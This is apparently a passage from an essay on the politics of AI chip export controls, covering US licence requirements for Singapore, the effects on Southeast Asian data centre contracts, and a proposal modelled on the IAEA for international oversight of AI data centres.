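*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an exclusive "small circle" that blockades the AI supply chain in the name of security. China has an interest in saying so, but some partners of the United States have grounds for a similar complaint. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and four days later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

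Countries with data centres also stand to lose money. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Under the US rule, these contracts depend on case-by-case decisions in Washington, while American companies can equip data centres in the same countries without a licence. No agreed standard exists, so a government that objects can't show that its data centre operators have met one.

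The United States can reply that no country has a right to American technology and a licence requirement is not a ban. Singapore's signature doesn't stop smugglers from using Singapore companies, and the alleged diversions give US officials reason to worry. Officials also need some discretion, since smugglers would quickly learn to work around a precise public list of warning signs. These replies justify having controls, but they don't explain why the US government can't publish what a country must do to get off its list, as the FATF does.

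An international organisation could make the decisions less one-sided, but powerful countries might not join one they couldn't influence. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Countries without leading AI companies would have seats too, and small countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies.

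Foreign inspectors in the leading countries might learn how to build the most advanced models, so Trager and colleagues would leave inspections there to each country's own regulator. The organisation would review the regulator but would not normally enter the data centres. Malaysia would then have to accept the US government's word about a data centre in Texas, and the United States would have to accept China's word about one in Inner Mongolia.
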